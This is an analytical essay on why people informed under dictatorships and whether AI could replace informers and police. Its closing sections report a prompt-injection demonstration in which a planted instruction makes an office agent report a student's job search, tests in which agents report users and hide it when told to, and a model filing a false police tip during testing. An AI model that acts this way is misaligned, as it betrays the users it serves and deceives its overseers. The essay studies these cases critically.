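According to The Concord Review (2021), Lenin proposed in December 1918 that the state should shoot people who made false denunciations, but his colleagues settled on one or two years' punishment. Gateway to Russia's *Why people voluntarily denounced each other in the USSR* notes that under the criminal code of 1926, people could go to prison for making a false accusation, and also for failing to report a counter-revolutionary crime they reliably knew about. Someone with only a suspicion had to guess whether reporting it or staying silent was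 more dangerous, and during the Terror silence must often have seemed the greater risk.

It is hard to say how well the German checks worked. McDonough cites a study of cases in the Würzburg area that began with tips from the public. Only 20 per cent went to court, and 75 per cent ended without a conviction. These figures cannot both describe all the cases, because at least 80 per cent must have ended without a conviction if only 20 per cent went to court. If the 75 per cent refers to cases that reached court, only about one tip in 20 led to a conviction. Many of the others were presumably false or trivial. But the Gestapo could also warn people or send them to a camp without a trial, so a tip that led to no conviction could still have been accurate, and the accused could still have been harmed.

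### Why a regime may tolerate errors

A false accusation can frighten people almost as much as a true one, and Mann stresses how much strain even a dropped case could cause. The Gestapo often summoned people by postcard to answer "a few questions" at eight in the evening, and those summoned had no idea how the questioning would end. Their friends and neighbours might hear about the summons but never learn that the accusation was false.

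Some evidence suggests that people became more careful. McDonough cites court files from Augsburg in which 75 per cent of cases in 1933 began when someone overheard anti-Nazi remarks in a pub, compared with 10 per cent by 1939. People had probably learned not to talk politics in pubs, although the share could also have fallen because more reports came from other places. The figures do not separate the effect of false accusations from that of true ones.

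Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, argue that a dictator with poor information about his enemies will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies. They compare this prediction with Stalin's three major waves of repression, using his archives. A much simplified version of the reasoning shows why it might be true. Suppose that a regime gains $B$ by jailing an opponent and loses $C$ by jailing anyone else, and that a share $p$ of the names on its list are right. If it cannot check the names, it will jail everyone on the list when

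$$pB > (1-p)C$$

With 300 right names and 9,990 wrong ones, this happens if the regime thinks jailing one opponent is worth jailing about 33 innocent people. A ruler who fears a coup or an invasion and cares little about his subjects could easily think so.

This theory explains why a ruler might accept errors, but his officers may have their own reasons. Stalin's police were judged on whether they met their "limits", as VoxEU's *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns* explains, so an officer with a quota to fill gained nothing by proving a prisoner innocent.

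### When obedience stops paying

Errors also harm the regime. People obey out of fear only if obeying makes them safer. If the police punish loyal people as often as opponents, a frightened person has no reason to stay loyal and may be safer resisting or fleeing.

The incentive to obey depends on how much more likely the regime is to punish opponents than loyal people. In the earlier example, a regime that punishes everyone whom citizens report will punish 30 per cent of opponents and 1 per cent of everyone else, so someone who gives up opposition lowers his risk by 29 percentage points. The regime can therefore be wrong about 97 per cent of the people it punishes and still give everyone a strong reason to obey. If false reports become so common that it also punishes 25 per cent of loyal people, giving up opposition lowers the risk by only five points.

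Good behaviour gave some groups little protection. A former kulak in 1937 could not change what the police had on file about his past, and the Nazis persecuted Jews for who they were.

Heydrich did want other Germans to benefit from obedience. His decree told local Gestapo chiefs to lecture people who had slipped up for excusable reasons, with the stated aim of encouraging and convincing them, not merely intimidating them. A regime that wants popular support has more reason to check accusations against its own supporters than against people it already regards as enemies. In wartime it also needed its engineers and armaments workers, and a jealous colleague could get them removed from their jobs by writing a denunciation.

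### Flooding the reporting channel

Opponents can exploit the police's trouble with bad information by deliberately sending false reports. The best-documented case comes from the United States, where the government opened a hotline called VOICE in 2017 for victims of crimes by immigrants. Many people thought the hotline, though not a political police service, would encourage callers to inform on immigrants, and they set out to disrupt it.

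Laufer and Grupen (2022), in *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, analysed 5,164 of the hotline's call logs. Some callers described UFOs and extraterrestrials, while others insulted the operators, gave their views on politics, played music or said nothing. Laufer and Grupen sorted the logs by topic, using software that groups texts with similar meanings. The spam fell into 34 topics and the genuine calls into 13. Log entries of more than 150 words were much more likely to be spam.

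These differences made most of the spam easy to recognise. Laufer and Grupen think a person could identify it accurately after a quick look at the topics. The jokes did little to hide the genuine tips, though they may have attracted attention online. They did waste time, since an operator has to listen to a caller before deciding he is not serious. A flood of text messages would waste less time, because software could discard the obvious nonsense before anyone read it.

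Laufer and Grupen mention a similar attack on Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group that collected tips from the public. They write that such attacks make the collected information useless. Their results for VOICE suggest that this claim is too strong, at least when the false reports are as obvious as those sent to VOICE.

Believable false reports would do far more harm, and Laufer and Grupen expected language models to make them easier to produce. If opponents added 10,000 plausible false names to the 10,290 in the earlier example, the share of correct names would fall from 2.9 to 1.5 per cent, and checking them all would take about 160 officers a year instead of 82. The police would have to ignore many more reports or act on them without checking.

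But a believable report has to accuse someone. Police with a population register can quickly find out if that person does not exist, and they may arrest him if he does. With Iran's Nazer app, for example, a made-up number plate presumably matches no car, while a real one can lead to a threatening text to a woman who has done nothing. Flooding such a system with convincing reports would therefore mean doing to strangers what the lover in Düsseldorf did to his rival. If the police did not believe the reports, they could trace the phones used to send them and prosecute the senders for false accusation.

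The Russian joke app My Denunciation kept real reports from reaching the police. This approach is safer for everyone else because nobody has to accuse an innocent person, but the app could intercept reports only from people who thought it was genuine.

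## Why people informed: explanations tested against the cases

People's motives for informing affect what would make them stop. A woman who reports her neighbour because she believes in the regime may stop after it loses a war, but one who wants his flat probably won't. Each of the usual explanations also predicts who will accuse whom, and historians can sometimes check these predictions against the files.

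| Main reason for informing | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Belief in the regime | Reports follow its popularity and concern the people it calls enemies |
| Duty of office | Officials, party members and employers report more than others do |
| Fear | People report when they are in danger themselves, and name whomever the police want |
| Material need | Reports increase when the state pays or when jobs and flats are scarce |
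| Private quarrels | People report someone they know, usually one person at a time |

### Threats and volunteers

Bergemann (2019) compares the Spanish Inquisition, Romanov Russia and Nazi Germany in *Judge Thy Neighbor*. He argues that denunciation helped the authorities in all three mainly because it served people's local interests, not because people were loyal. He distinguishes a "coercion model", in which the authorities threaten people who keep quiet or reward those who talk, from a "volunteer model", in which they offer only a willingness to listen and act. The Roman Empire and Restoration England, which Fitzpatrick cites as paying for reports, fit the coercion model.

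A system that threatens people into informing should produce different accusations from one that relies on volunteers. Someone under threat wants to satisfy the authorities, so he names the sort of person they are looking for, and several if he can. A volunteer wants to hurt a rival, so he names one person, usually someone who lives nearby and has about the same standing as he does.

The Inquisition switched from one system to the other. Its targets were conversos, Jews who had become Christians and their descendants, whom it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. When an inquisitor arrived in a village, he usually gave people 30 days to confess and tell him all they knew about others. In return he promised that they would not be tried or burned at the stake. Inquisitors mostly broke this promise. In Valencia, 88 per cent of the people who cooperated on these terms later stood trial. By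 1500 this was common knowledge, and the Inquisition stopped making the promise but kept asking for denunciations.

Bergemann compared 171 denunciations from the Soria area before 1500 with 297 from 1500 to 1502. He left out denunciations by Jews, whom the threat had not affected.

| | Before 1500 | From 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Accused lived in the same village | 48% | 63% |
| Accuser and accused had a close relationship | 27% | 51% |
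| Accuser named more than one person | 23% | 13% |
| Accusation concerned Jewish practices | 46% | 27% |
| Accused was already dead | 25% | 5% |

The Inquisition put dead people on trial, so a frightened converso could satisfy an inquisitor by naming someone who had died, but nobody could get ahead of a rival that way.

The change in the rules is probably not the only cause of the differences. The first inquisitors to arrive would have heard stories going back decades, many of them second-hand and about people who had since died or who lived far away. Later inquisitors would have heard more recent ones. Spain also expelled its remaining Jews in 1492, which may have left conversos with fewer Jewish customs to report.

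Bergemann avoids this problem in the Russian case by comparing people who denounced others in the same period. A rule called the Sovereign's Word and Deed required Russians to report any treasonable word or act against the tsar. Fitzpatrick counts such reporting as a legal duty, but Bergemann treats it as voluntary in practice, because people who had kept quiet showed no fear of punishment. Many prisoners, by contrast, believed that valuable information would get them released, and a man could interrupt his own beating by shouting that he knew of a Sovereign's Word or Deed.

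Of 177 denunciations by people in prison or under arrest, 18 per cent named more than one person, compared with 3 per cent of 234 denunciations by free people. The accuser never named anyone in 32 per cent of the prisoners' cases, compared with 7 per cent of the free people's. Investigators judged 74 per cent of the prisoners' accusations false, compared with 28 per cent of the free people's. Prisoners may have been readier to lie in the first place, but that would not obviously make them accuse more people at once. The Spanish and Russian comparisons have different weaknesses, but both support Bergemann's distinction, so it seems sound.

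His further claim, that a state controls people best when it leaves them free to choose whom to denounce, has less support. He points out that Nazi Germany had about one secret policeman for every 10,000 people and the Soviet Union one for every 500. But the Soviet police also ran labour camps and arrested people by quota, so they needed more staff regardless of how willing people were to inform.

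Threats can also spread from one person to the next. *Endogenous dynamics of denunciation*, by Estévez, Salihović and Sgourev, studies the trial of a group of Waldensians, a Christian movement the medieval Church condemned as heretical. It treats denunciation as a response to growing pressure, and each denunciation as a source of pressure on others in the same social circle. The NKVD got names from prisoners in much the same way.

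### State force for private use

The historian Jan Gross, who studied Poland under German and Soviet occupation, argues that such regimes are powerful partly because they let every citizen use state force in private quarrels. When the Soviet Union took over eastern Poland in 1939, its officials stopped trying to protect people from violence. Anyone could try to have the state attack a personal enemy, so everyone was at risk. People's existing quarrels gave them enough reason to inform, and the regime did not have to persuade them of anything.

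Gross's argument fits Muscovy well. Bergemann quotes a later writer, Pierre-Charles Levesque, who observed that the lowliest pauper could have the most respectable citizen arrested. In the files that record both people's social groups, 55 per cent of the free denouncers accused someone from a different group. This fits Gross's argument better than Bergemann's prediction that volunteers mostly accuse their equals, although prisoners accused people from other groups even more often.

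"Every citizen" is too strong for the later cases. A German Jew could hardly have used the Gestapo against a Nazi neighbour, and Soviet farm workers who complained about their chairman might be punished themselves. People could ask for the state's help, but those it already favoured were much more likely to get it.

### When a grudge becomes dangerous to act on

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas builds his explanation of denunciation on the danger that the person denounced may have friends on the other side. Armed groups need names because their enemies hide among civilians and killing at random drives people to the other side. Villagers with grudges can supply those names. In Kalyvas's account, the group gets rid of a suspected collaborator, and the villager gets rid of an enemy without having to kill him.

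The victim's family can then denounce the denouncer to the rival group. Let $x$ be what a villager gains from his enemy's death, $y$ what he loses if he is killed himself, and $q$ the chance that the family manages to take revenge. If the group acts on a denunciation with probability $p$, the villager's expected gain, when nobody has denounced him first, is

$$p(x - qy)$$

He will therefore denounce his enemy only if $x$ is greater than $qy$. $p$ does not affect this choice, because the family has nothing to avenge if the group does nothing. Kalyvas illustrates the model with $x = 33$ and $y = 100$, so the villager will denounce his enemy only if the chance of revenge is below 33 per cent.

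That chance depends on who controls the area:

- **One side has full control.** Denouncing is safe, but few people dare to help the enemy. The group assumes that most accusations are false and ignores them.
- **One side is stronger, but the other can still get in.** There are real collaborators to find, and the stronger side can protect people who name them. Kalyvas expects most of the targeted killing here.
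- **The two sides are equally strong.** Either can take revenge, so people keep quiet. Both groups badly want names and get hardly any.

Kalyvas (2012), in *Empirics II*, tested the model in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, using interviews and court archives to reconstruct the civil war of the 1940s village by village. The results broadly supported the model. He thinks there was less killing than predicted in some places because villagers who had once avoided violence under pressure went on sparing one another. Where there was more killing than predicted, people wanted revenge badly enough to ignore the danger, although they usually waited until the danger was small.

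Later research, reviewed in Kalyvas's *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012), supports the model only in part. As the model predicts, the Vietcong in Vietnam carried out most of their targeted killings in hamlets they controlled mostly but not fully. But in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, paramilitaries identified victims even in districts guerrillas largely controlled. They got their information mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides, so they did not need denunciations from local people.

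Kalyvas's model needs changing to explain a dictatorship. The Nazis had full control of Germany, yet the Gestapo did not ignore denunciations. This was probably because it was punishing jokes and love affairs, which were common, while the armed groups Kalyvas studied were looking for people who helped a rival army. His account of the denouncer's risk still applies. A German who reported a neighbour in 1941 had little reason to fear revenge, because no rival power could reach him.

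### Germany, East Germany and Russia

Nazi Germany is closest to the volunteer model. Ordinary people had no general duty to report, accusers and accused usually knew each other, and private motives outnumbered political ones among those Mann could identify. In several regions, reports of hostile remarks peaked in 1943 and 1944, as Germany was losing the war. They should have fallen if belief in the regime had been the main cause. But defeat also gave people more to complain about, so the peak does not rule out belief as a cause.

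The cases against Jews are harder to explain by private quarrels alone. In Krefeld before the war, denunciations started a much larger share of the cases against Jews than of other cases. If people had simply denounced whomever they disliked, the regime's official enemies should not have stood out in this way. Some accusers must have shared the regime's hatred of Jews. Others may have realised that the police would treat a Jewish rival more harshly.

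Accusers did not have to be rivals of the same standing, either. Waxman's (2019) review of *Judge Thy Neighbor* describes a countess in Silesia who went to Italy in 1942 and left her radio tuned to the BBC. Her housekeeper, nanny and kitchen maid found it. They were not competing with her for anything, but they knew what went on in her house.

Bergemann puts recruited informers in the coercion model, and the Stasi's informers belong there. As the model predicts, they reported on people who interested their handlers, not mainly on their own enemies. But "coercion" describes many of them poorly. In Hempel's survey, far more informers gave social necessity as a reason than threats, and party members were more common among those who agreed than among those who refused or broke off contact. This suggests that belief or a sense of duty mattered more to them than to most Gestapo denouncers. It could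 also mean that party members had more to lose by refusing.

Private quarrels explain some cases in Russia since 2022, such as that of a tenant who threatens to report a noisy neighbour for playing Ukrainian songs. They do not explain why "Anna Korobkova" denounced an anthropologist over a television interview. Belief, or pleasure in frightening people, is a better explanation for her actions. The volunteer informers Bergemann studied had to live near someone to resent him, but people can now resent strangers they encounter online.

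CEPA's *Russia's Denunciation Epidemic* attributes the return of denunciation to Russians' failure to come to terms with Stalinism. This failure may have made informing more acceptable, and young Russians, who are furthest from that period, do object to it less than their elders. But the failure existed before 2022, when the war and the new laws against criticising it came, so the war and the laws better explain the timing.

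### Why people's own explanations are poor evidence

Nobody Kalyvas met during his research in Greece would openly admit to having denounced anyone, although several people admitted to acts of violence. Informers who do explain themselves have an audience in mind. A man who wants his neighbour's flat can present himself as a loyal citizen while the regime lasts, and someone who informed out of loyalty can say after it falls that he was afraid. Captured East German spies had a similar reason to tell West German investigators that they had been threatened.

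Confessions have the same problem. Among the Muscovites who admitted that they had lied, 18 per cent of the free people and 2 per cent of the prisoners gave spite as their reason. Many others blamed drink or insanity, which probably seemed safer.

A convinced Nazi could mishear a remark or invent one about someone he considered an enemy. Bergemann therefore goes too far in taking the large number of false accusations as evidence that informers were not motivated by belief in the regime. Accurate accusations do not prove loyalty either. The Germans burned down the Norwegian village of Telavaag and deported its men after learning, correctly, that British agents passed through it. According to Kalyvas, their source was a woman who had not received her share of the coffee the agents brought.

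It is therefore safer to look at what people did, especially when the rules changed. The Soria files do not record what most accusers felt, but they show whom people named before and after the Inquisition withdrew its promise.

### What makes people more or less likely to inform

Almost every community has grudges, so Kalyvas thinks the amount of denunciation depends more on what holds people back. Strong solidarity helps prevent denunciation, though it takes only a few people to break the silence. In Chimbal, a town in Guatemala, almost nobody died under army occupation, and residents told an anthropologist that this was because they had not denounced one another.

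The law matters too, as Dörner argued about Nazi Germany. When a state forbids more, people with grudges need to invent accusations less often. The Inquisition, for example, punished even curses spoken in anger, so a quarrel could itself produce an offence to report.

Authorities made denunciation easier long before reporting apps existed. Inquisitors, for example, travelled from village to village, which saved their informants a journey. But people in Muscovy still came forward even though officials could jail or torture a denouncer during the investigation.

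Severe punishment makes a report more useful to someone who wants to destroy a rival. Bergemann suggests that fair trials reduce malicious reports because they make an innocent person less likely to suffer. But severe punishment also deters people who only want to cause a little trouble, as it may have done in wartime Düsseldorf.

In June 1944 the small Greek town of Ermioni had to decide whether to hand 15 local men over to the Germans. An assembly of 80 people voted in secret to deport more than half of them. The result surprised everyone, so a smaller committee asked for advice in nearby Kranidi, where the Germans had just shot six men whom the townspeople had handed over. Ermioni then freed all its prisoners.

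Fear of revenge deters people from informing most when the accused has armed friends nearby, as in much of Ireland in 1920. One Greek villager told Kalyvas that he never denounced the men who had caused his uncle's death because partisans were still moving around the area. Police can reduce this fear by keeping an accuser's name secret, but in a small place people often guess it. When the Germans brought a hooded informer to one Greek village to point out members of the resistance, so many people recognised him that he had to take off the hood.

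## Would AI replace informers, officers or both?

Many people who could have informed on a neighbour kept quiet because they feared revenge, liked him or did not care. None of these reasons applies to a program that reads the neighbour's messages. But informers did more than overhear remarks, and officers did more than make arrests, so whether AI would replace either depends on the task.

### Six tasks in a political case

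Someone has to notice an offence, identify the person who committed it, interpret what he meant, check the accusation, decide what to do with him and, if necessary, arrest him.

| Task | Who used to do it | What AI can do in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Neighbours, informers, officials | Read text, listen to recordings and watch video on a huge scale, but only where a device records them |
| Identify | The accuser, or officers using registers | Match a face, phone or number plate to a name, often within seconds |
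| Interpret | Handlers and desk officers | Recognise irony, code words and veiled complaints, with some errors |
| Check | Officers questioning witnesses | Compare an accusation with messages, location data and earlier reports |
| Decide | Officers, prosecutors, courts, party officials | Rank suspects, recommend penalties and issue minor ones automatically |
| Arrest | Police | Help to find the suspect, but not detain him |

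Machines have the clearest advantage over people in identifying strangers, as when Iran's police look up a number plate in the vehicle register.

Automated surveillance used to be weakest at interpretation. Language models interpret text much better than keyword searches do, but they still misjudge what people intend. OpenAI scans ChatGPT users' conversations for signs of planned violence. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review the flagged conversations because software may detect a warning sign but misinterpret what the user meant.

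AI could also speed up the checking that took the Gestapo so long. Software could find a quarrel between accuser and accused in seconds if they had it by text message, but an officer would still have to ask the neighbours about one that was only spoken.

The human role in deciding what to do can become a formality. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems for policing and surveillance in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including the platform that selected people for investigation in Xinjiang. It finds that users often failed to follow the rules on human oversight, which made the oversight worthless. If an officer approves hundreds of names a day without reading the files, the software is in effect making the decisions, although the officer is still responsible for them.

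Arrest still requires people, but many penalties do not. Iran's police could send almost a million warning texts in two months because nobody had to visit the women who received them.

### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

Suppose that a country of 16 million people, about the size of East Germany, wants software to read everything its citizens write to one another. Each person sends 100 messages a day, and each message has 50 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. That makes

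$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 100 \times 50 = 80 \text{ billion tokens a day}$$

This is roughly 60 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, so reading them all would take 500,000 people, more than five times the Stasi's entire staff in 1989.

The price of machine reading depends on the model. In 2025 Google's list price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models, was $0.10 per million input tokens. More capable models can cost 10 or 50 times as much. The last column of the table assumes that an officer costs $20,000 a year, an invented and deliberately low figure.

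| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year | Officers the same money would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $8,000 | $2.9 million | 146 |
| $1 | $80,000 | $29 million | 1,460 |
| $5 | $400,000 | $146 million | 7,300 |

At the same wage, the Stasi's 12,000 or so handlers would cost $240 million a year and its whole staff $1.8 billion. The most expensive option in the table costs less than the handlers alone, and the cheapest costs about as much as a small local office. Instructions to the model and its short verdicts would add perhaps a tenth to the cost of each option.

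The police could use the expensive model only on text that a cheaper one had flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of this kind, which the company ran to find out whether any of its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. A simple first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. If the police used the $0.10 model first and passed 1.9 per cent of the text to the $5 model, the second stage would cost about $7,600 a day, slightly less than the first.

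Anthropic's search also shows that a system that reads everything in a collection can still miss things if the collection is incomplete. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts left out a set that should have been included, and one of the omitted transcripts contained a break-in.

The calculation also assumes that the state can obtain the messages. If an app encrypts them so that only the sender and recipient can read them, the police need access to one of the phones or help from the app's maker. A state whose opponents use foreign apps might spend more on obtaining messages than on having a model read them. It would probably also have to run the model on its own computers, since a foreign provider might refuse the work.

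Following up the results would cost far more than the reading. If the software flags one person in 1,000 each day, the police get 16,000 names a day, and most will probably be wrong if the police are looking for something as rare as a conspiracy. At two working days per name, checking them would keep 32,000 officers busy, more than twice the number of "political-operative" officers the Stasi had. The police would have to flag fewer people, let software do most of the checking, or punish people without checking. A police force with cheap reading software might therefore need far fewer informers but still want more officers.

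### What recorded data still miss

Much of what people say at the kitchen table still leaves no record, but the police could record it if they could switch on the microphone of a phone in the room. Getting into the phones would be a bigger obstacle than paying to process the recordings. If each person says 15,000 words a day, 16 million people produce about 320 billion tokens, four times as many as in their messages. Reading the transcripts would cost $32,000 a day at the lowest price above, plus the cost of turning speech into text.

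Even without audio, location data can show that the same eight phones were in one flat every Thursday evening. People can leave their phones at home, but that can look suspicious too, as giving up a smartphone did in Xinjiang.

Trust is harder to record, because membership lists and message counts do not always show whose advice a group follows, or which member is losing heart and might talk. An informer who has sat through the meetings may know both. He can also change what happens, as in 1936, when a Gestapo informer lured two communist leaders in Cologne into staged meetings. Listening alone could not have done that. A language model can run a false account in an online group and might win its members' confidence there, but it cannot attend a meeting in someone's flat.

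This suggests that software could most easily replace the many Stasi informers who reported on ordinary workplaces and institutions, because people now put in writing much of what those informers used to hear. The few who had contact with suspected enemies would be much harder to replace.

Personal AI agents, programs that read a user's files, write emails and run errands, could narrow this gap too. The Gestapo wanted informers whom the conspirators already trusted, and people trust such an agent with their diaries, drafts and private worries. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. In the invented scenario, a doctoral student asked the agent for a summary of his tasks. His supervisor had planted a hidden instruction for the agent to forward the summary and mention "career growth opportunities".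 The agent found a job offer from a start-up among the student's files and reported it to the supervisor.

Jeong and his colleagues knew of no case in which someone had used an agent this way outside a test. They note that Malta plans to give every citizen a free account with an AI assistant, and that Estonia provides one to secondary-school students. These programs show that a state can quickly give almost everyone an agent, though neither is a surveillance scheme. If almost everyone had one, a citizen who refused to use it might stand out.

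### AI systems that report their users

An AI agent may also report someone without being asked. This first drew wide attention in May 2025, when Anthropic published test results for Claude 4. The model might contact the authorities if its instructions told it to take initiative and it found evidence of wrongdoing (Willison, 2025, *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM*). The developer Theo Browne then built a test called SnitchBench, which suggested that other companies' models could do the same.

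Those early tests concerned serious wrongdoing, such as fraud that endangered the public. Jeong and colleagues included private matters as well. They wrote 303 scenarios set in companies, schools and police forces, and another 27 with nothing to report. In each, an agent had to summarise 11 documents and could also send email. Some scenarios contained evidence of a crime or a safety failure, while others revealed only that someone was looking for another job or held certain political or religious views.

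The basic instructions told the agents to act according to their values and did not mention reporting. Six of the ten models still sometimes reported someone. Four did so rarely, but the Chinese model GLM 5.1 did so in more than 35 per cent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90 per cent.

The researchers then spent less than $12 having another AI model rewrite the instructions to encourage reporting. Nine of the ten models now reported someone in 75 to 97 per cent of scenarios, although the researchers had tuned the instructions on only one of them. Most models still reported nobody in the harmless scenarios. The rates were lower for private matters, which agents reported within the organisation in 46 to 84 per cent of cases in the five models with separate figures.

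A model's tendency not to inform is weak protection against whoever writes its instructions. A Stasi officer could spend a year vetting a candidate who then refused or confessed to his target, as Rolf did. In the test, a few edits to the instructions were enough to make nearly every model inform. When the researchers asked four models whether they had contacted anyone, all answered truthfully every time, but after an instruction to conceal it, they admitted it in fewer than 10 per cent of the cases they had reported.

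But under the basic instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes treated the monitoring itself as the offence. In 36 per cent of runs on private matters, it wrote to a government body about the employer's surveillance of staff, though it also reported the employee to a government body in 61 per cent of runs. The rewritten instructions made its reports more predictable. The scenarios were artificial, and a model may behave differently with a real person's messy files.

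Companies have their own rules for telling the police about users. In April 2026 OpenAI said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* quotes wording from 2025, under which the company "may refer" such cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day. These are very few, and the rule concerns violence rather than opinions.

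Companies also face pressure to report more. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI had flagged the killer's conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges in its lawsuit that safety staff wanted to alert the police but the company's leaders overruled them. If a company can be sued for not reporting but rarely for reporting too much, it will tend to report more people, including more harmless ones.

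Governments can also ask for user data. OpenAI (2026) promises to hand it over only in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, or under a valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms. But a dictatorship could require a domestic company to report criticism of the government, and the same steps of automatic detection, human review and referral would work just as well for that.

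### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a police site for unsolved murders, where the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a case.

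The tip did little damage. The site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the same date. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites among four kinds of unintended behaviour. The company says the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

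No grudge, belief or fear motivated the program's tip, so the usual explanations for denunciation don't fit it. A court could jail the Düsseldorf man who planted the leaflet, but it cannot punish or deter a program that way. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that the law still has to settle who is liable when an automated system wrongly reports someone. Until it does, a company or an official could blame the software for an accusation that nobody wants to defend.

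The spam filter that stopped one careless tip might not stop thousands of plausible ones from AI agents with access to real names and addresses. If the operators of a reporting channel cannot tell people from AI agents, they may have to require proof of identity, which would deter some current users.

### A model of surveillance and self-censorship

Surveillance also affects people whom nobody ever reports, because they expect that somebody might. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model this choice mathematically. Each person wants to express some level of dissent, $\delta$, between 0 and 1. The authority tolerates dissent up to a level $\tau$ and punishes anything above it that it observes. The chance that it observes an act of dissent $a$ is

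$$\nu + (1-\nu)a$$

where $\nu$ is the strength of its surveillance. A speech in a public square is easy to notice even without surveillance, while a quiet joke is not.

In the simpler version, every offence brings the same punishment, of severity $\psi$. People also differ in boldness, $\beta$, which measures how much they value speaking freely compared with staying safe. Someone whose views exceed what the authority tolerates will express them in full only if

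$$\beta(\delta-\tau) > \psi\,[\nu + (1-\nu)\delta]$$

Otherwise he says only as much as the authority allows. Suppose a person has $\delta = 0.6$ and $\beta = 2$, and the authority has $\tau = 0.2$ and $\psi = 1$. Speaking freely is worth 0.8 to him. With weak surveillance ($\nu = 0.1$), the expected punishment is 0.64, so he speaks freely. Strong surveillance ($\nu = 0.9$) raises it to 0.96 under the same law and penalty, so he holds back.

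By improving surveillance, AI would raise the chance of detection more for mild dissent, such as grumbling, than for bolder dissent, such as making speeches. For an act with $a = 0.1$, the same change raises the chance from 19 to 91 per cent, while for one with $a = 0.9$ it raises it only from 91 to 99 per cent.

The pattern is different if the punishment grows with the offence. Under imperfect surveillance, people with moderate views may express them fully because the risk is small, while those with more extreme views hold back somewhat. Under perfect surveillance, people whose views exceed the limit decide what to say only by weighing their boldness against the severity of the punishment.

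An authority that tolerates nothing, sees everything and threatens a harsh enough penalty can silence the entire population, which leaves it with nobody to punish. But a real government would not know in advance how harsh it had to be, so Daymude and colleagues also simulated one that starts with moderate policies and changes them by trial and error. It faced 100,000 people and kept any change that reduced its combined burden from dissent and punishment.

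In one run the authority first became more tolerant, since nearly everyone was speaking out and punishing them all would have been too burdensome. After about 250 rounds it began lowering its tolerance a little at a time and increasing surveillance and the severity of punishment, and people dissented a little less at each step. By round 5,000, or after about 14 years if a round lasts one day, it had suppressed almost all dissent. When people were bolder on average and moderately critical, the authority almost never arrived at such a policy and kept tolerating nearly everything.

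Early defiance works in the model because punishing a crowd takes a lot of resources. Surveillance takes none, so the model already assumes what AI might provide. If automatic fines also made punishment easier, the authority would have less reason to back down, and early defiance would protect people less. The model also leaves out police who refuse orders and, in its main version, friends who encourage each other to speak. Some evidence supports its basic prediction. After the scale of American online surveillance became public in June 2013, visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately.

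### Would people lose a check on the police?

The argument that AI would remove a check on political police goes as follows:

1. Political police needed help from many people.
2. Those people could withhold it.
3. AI can do the work instead.
4. So the public loses a check on the police.

Political police needed wide help to punish private remarks and forbidden relationships, but much less when they worked from lists or quotas, so the argument does not apply to all political policing. In some places the change it predicts is already under way. In Russia, for example, officers seem to start most cases of "discrediting" the army without a denouncer.

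One person could often withhold help from the police without being punished, but refusal widespread enough to disable the police was rare. In Ireland, it required an armed movement that punished those who talked.

Critics of the argument can therefore reply that ordinary people's refusal to help was never much of a check, because the regime needed only a willing minority and could always find one. On this view, replacing those helpers with AI would take little power away from ordinary people.

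This reply is right about the regime's survival, but it doesn't explain how individuals escaped punishment. Their main protection was that witnesses reported so few of the offences they saw or heard, as Dörner argued about hostile remarks. A witness who forgot a joke protected the person who told it as well as one who kept quiet on principle. If witnesses reported 2 per cent of hostile remarks, someone who made ten in a year had about an 18 per cent chance of being reported. If software caught half of all such remarks, his chance of detection would be 99.9 per cent.

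Exposing these offences would not mean punishing them all, and even the Gestapo did not want to pursue every grumbler. A modern government could send each offender an automatic warning, or simply keep the records. Keeping the records may be more dangerous, because if the police have a punishable remark on file for nearly every adult, they can wait until someone joins a strike or annoys an official, then prosecute him for a joke he made three years earlier.

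Sania and colleagues write that AI has dramatically reduced the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued before ChatGPT's release that AI surveillance makes a lasting repressive autocracy more likely, and that such a regime could permanently destroy humanity's potential. Their argument concerns what a state can learn about its citizens and the power this gives it. A ruler who learned everything would still need people to act on it. To do without human cooperation altogether, he would also need machines that could guard prisoners and break up crowds.

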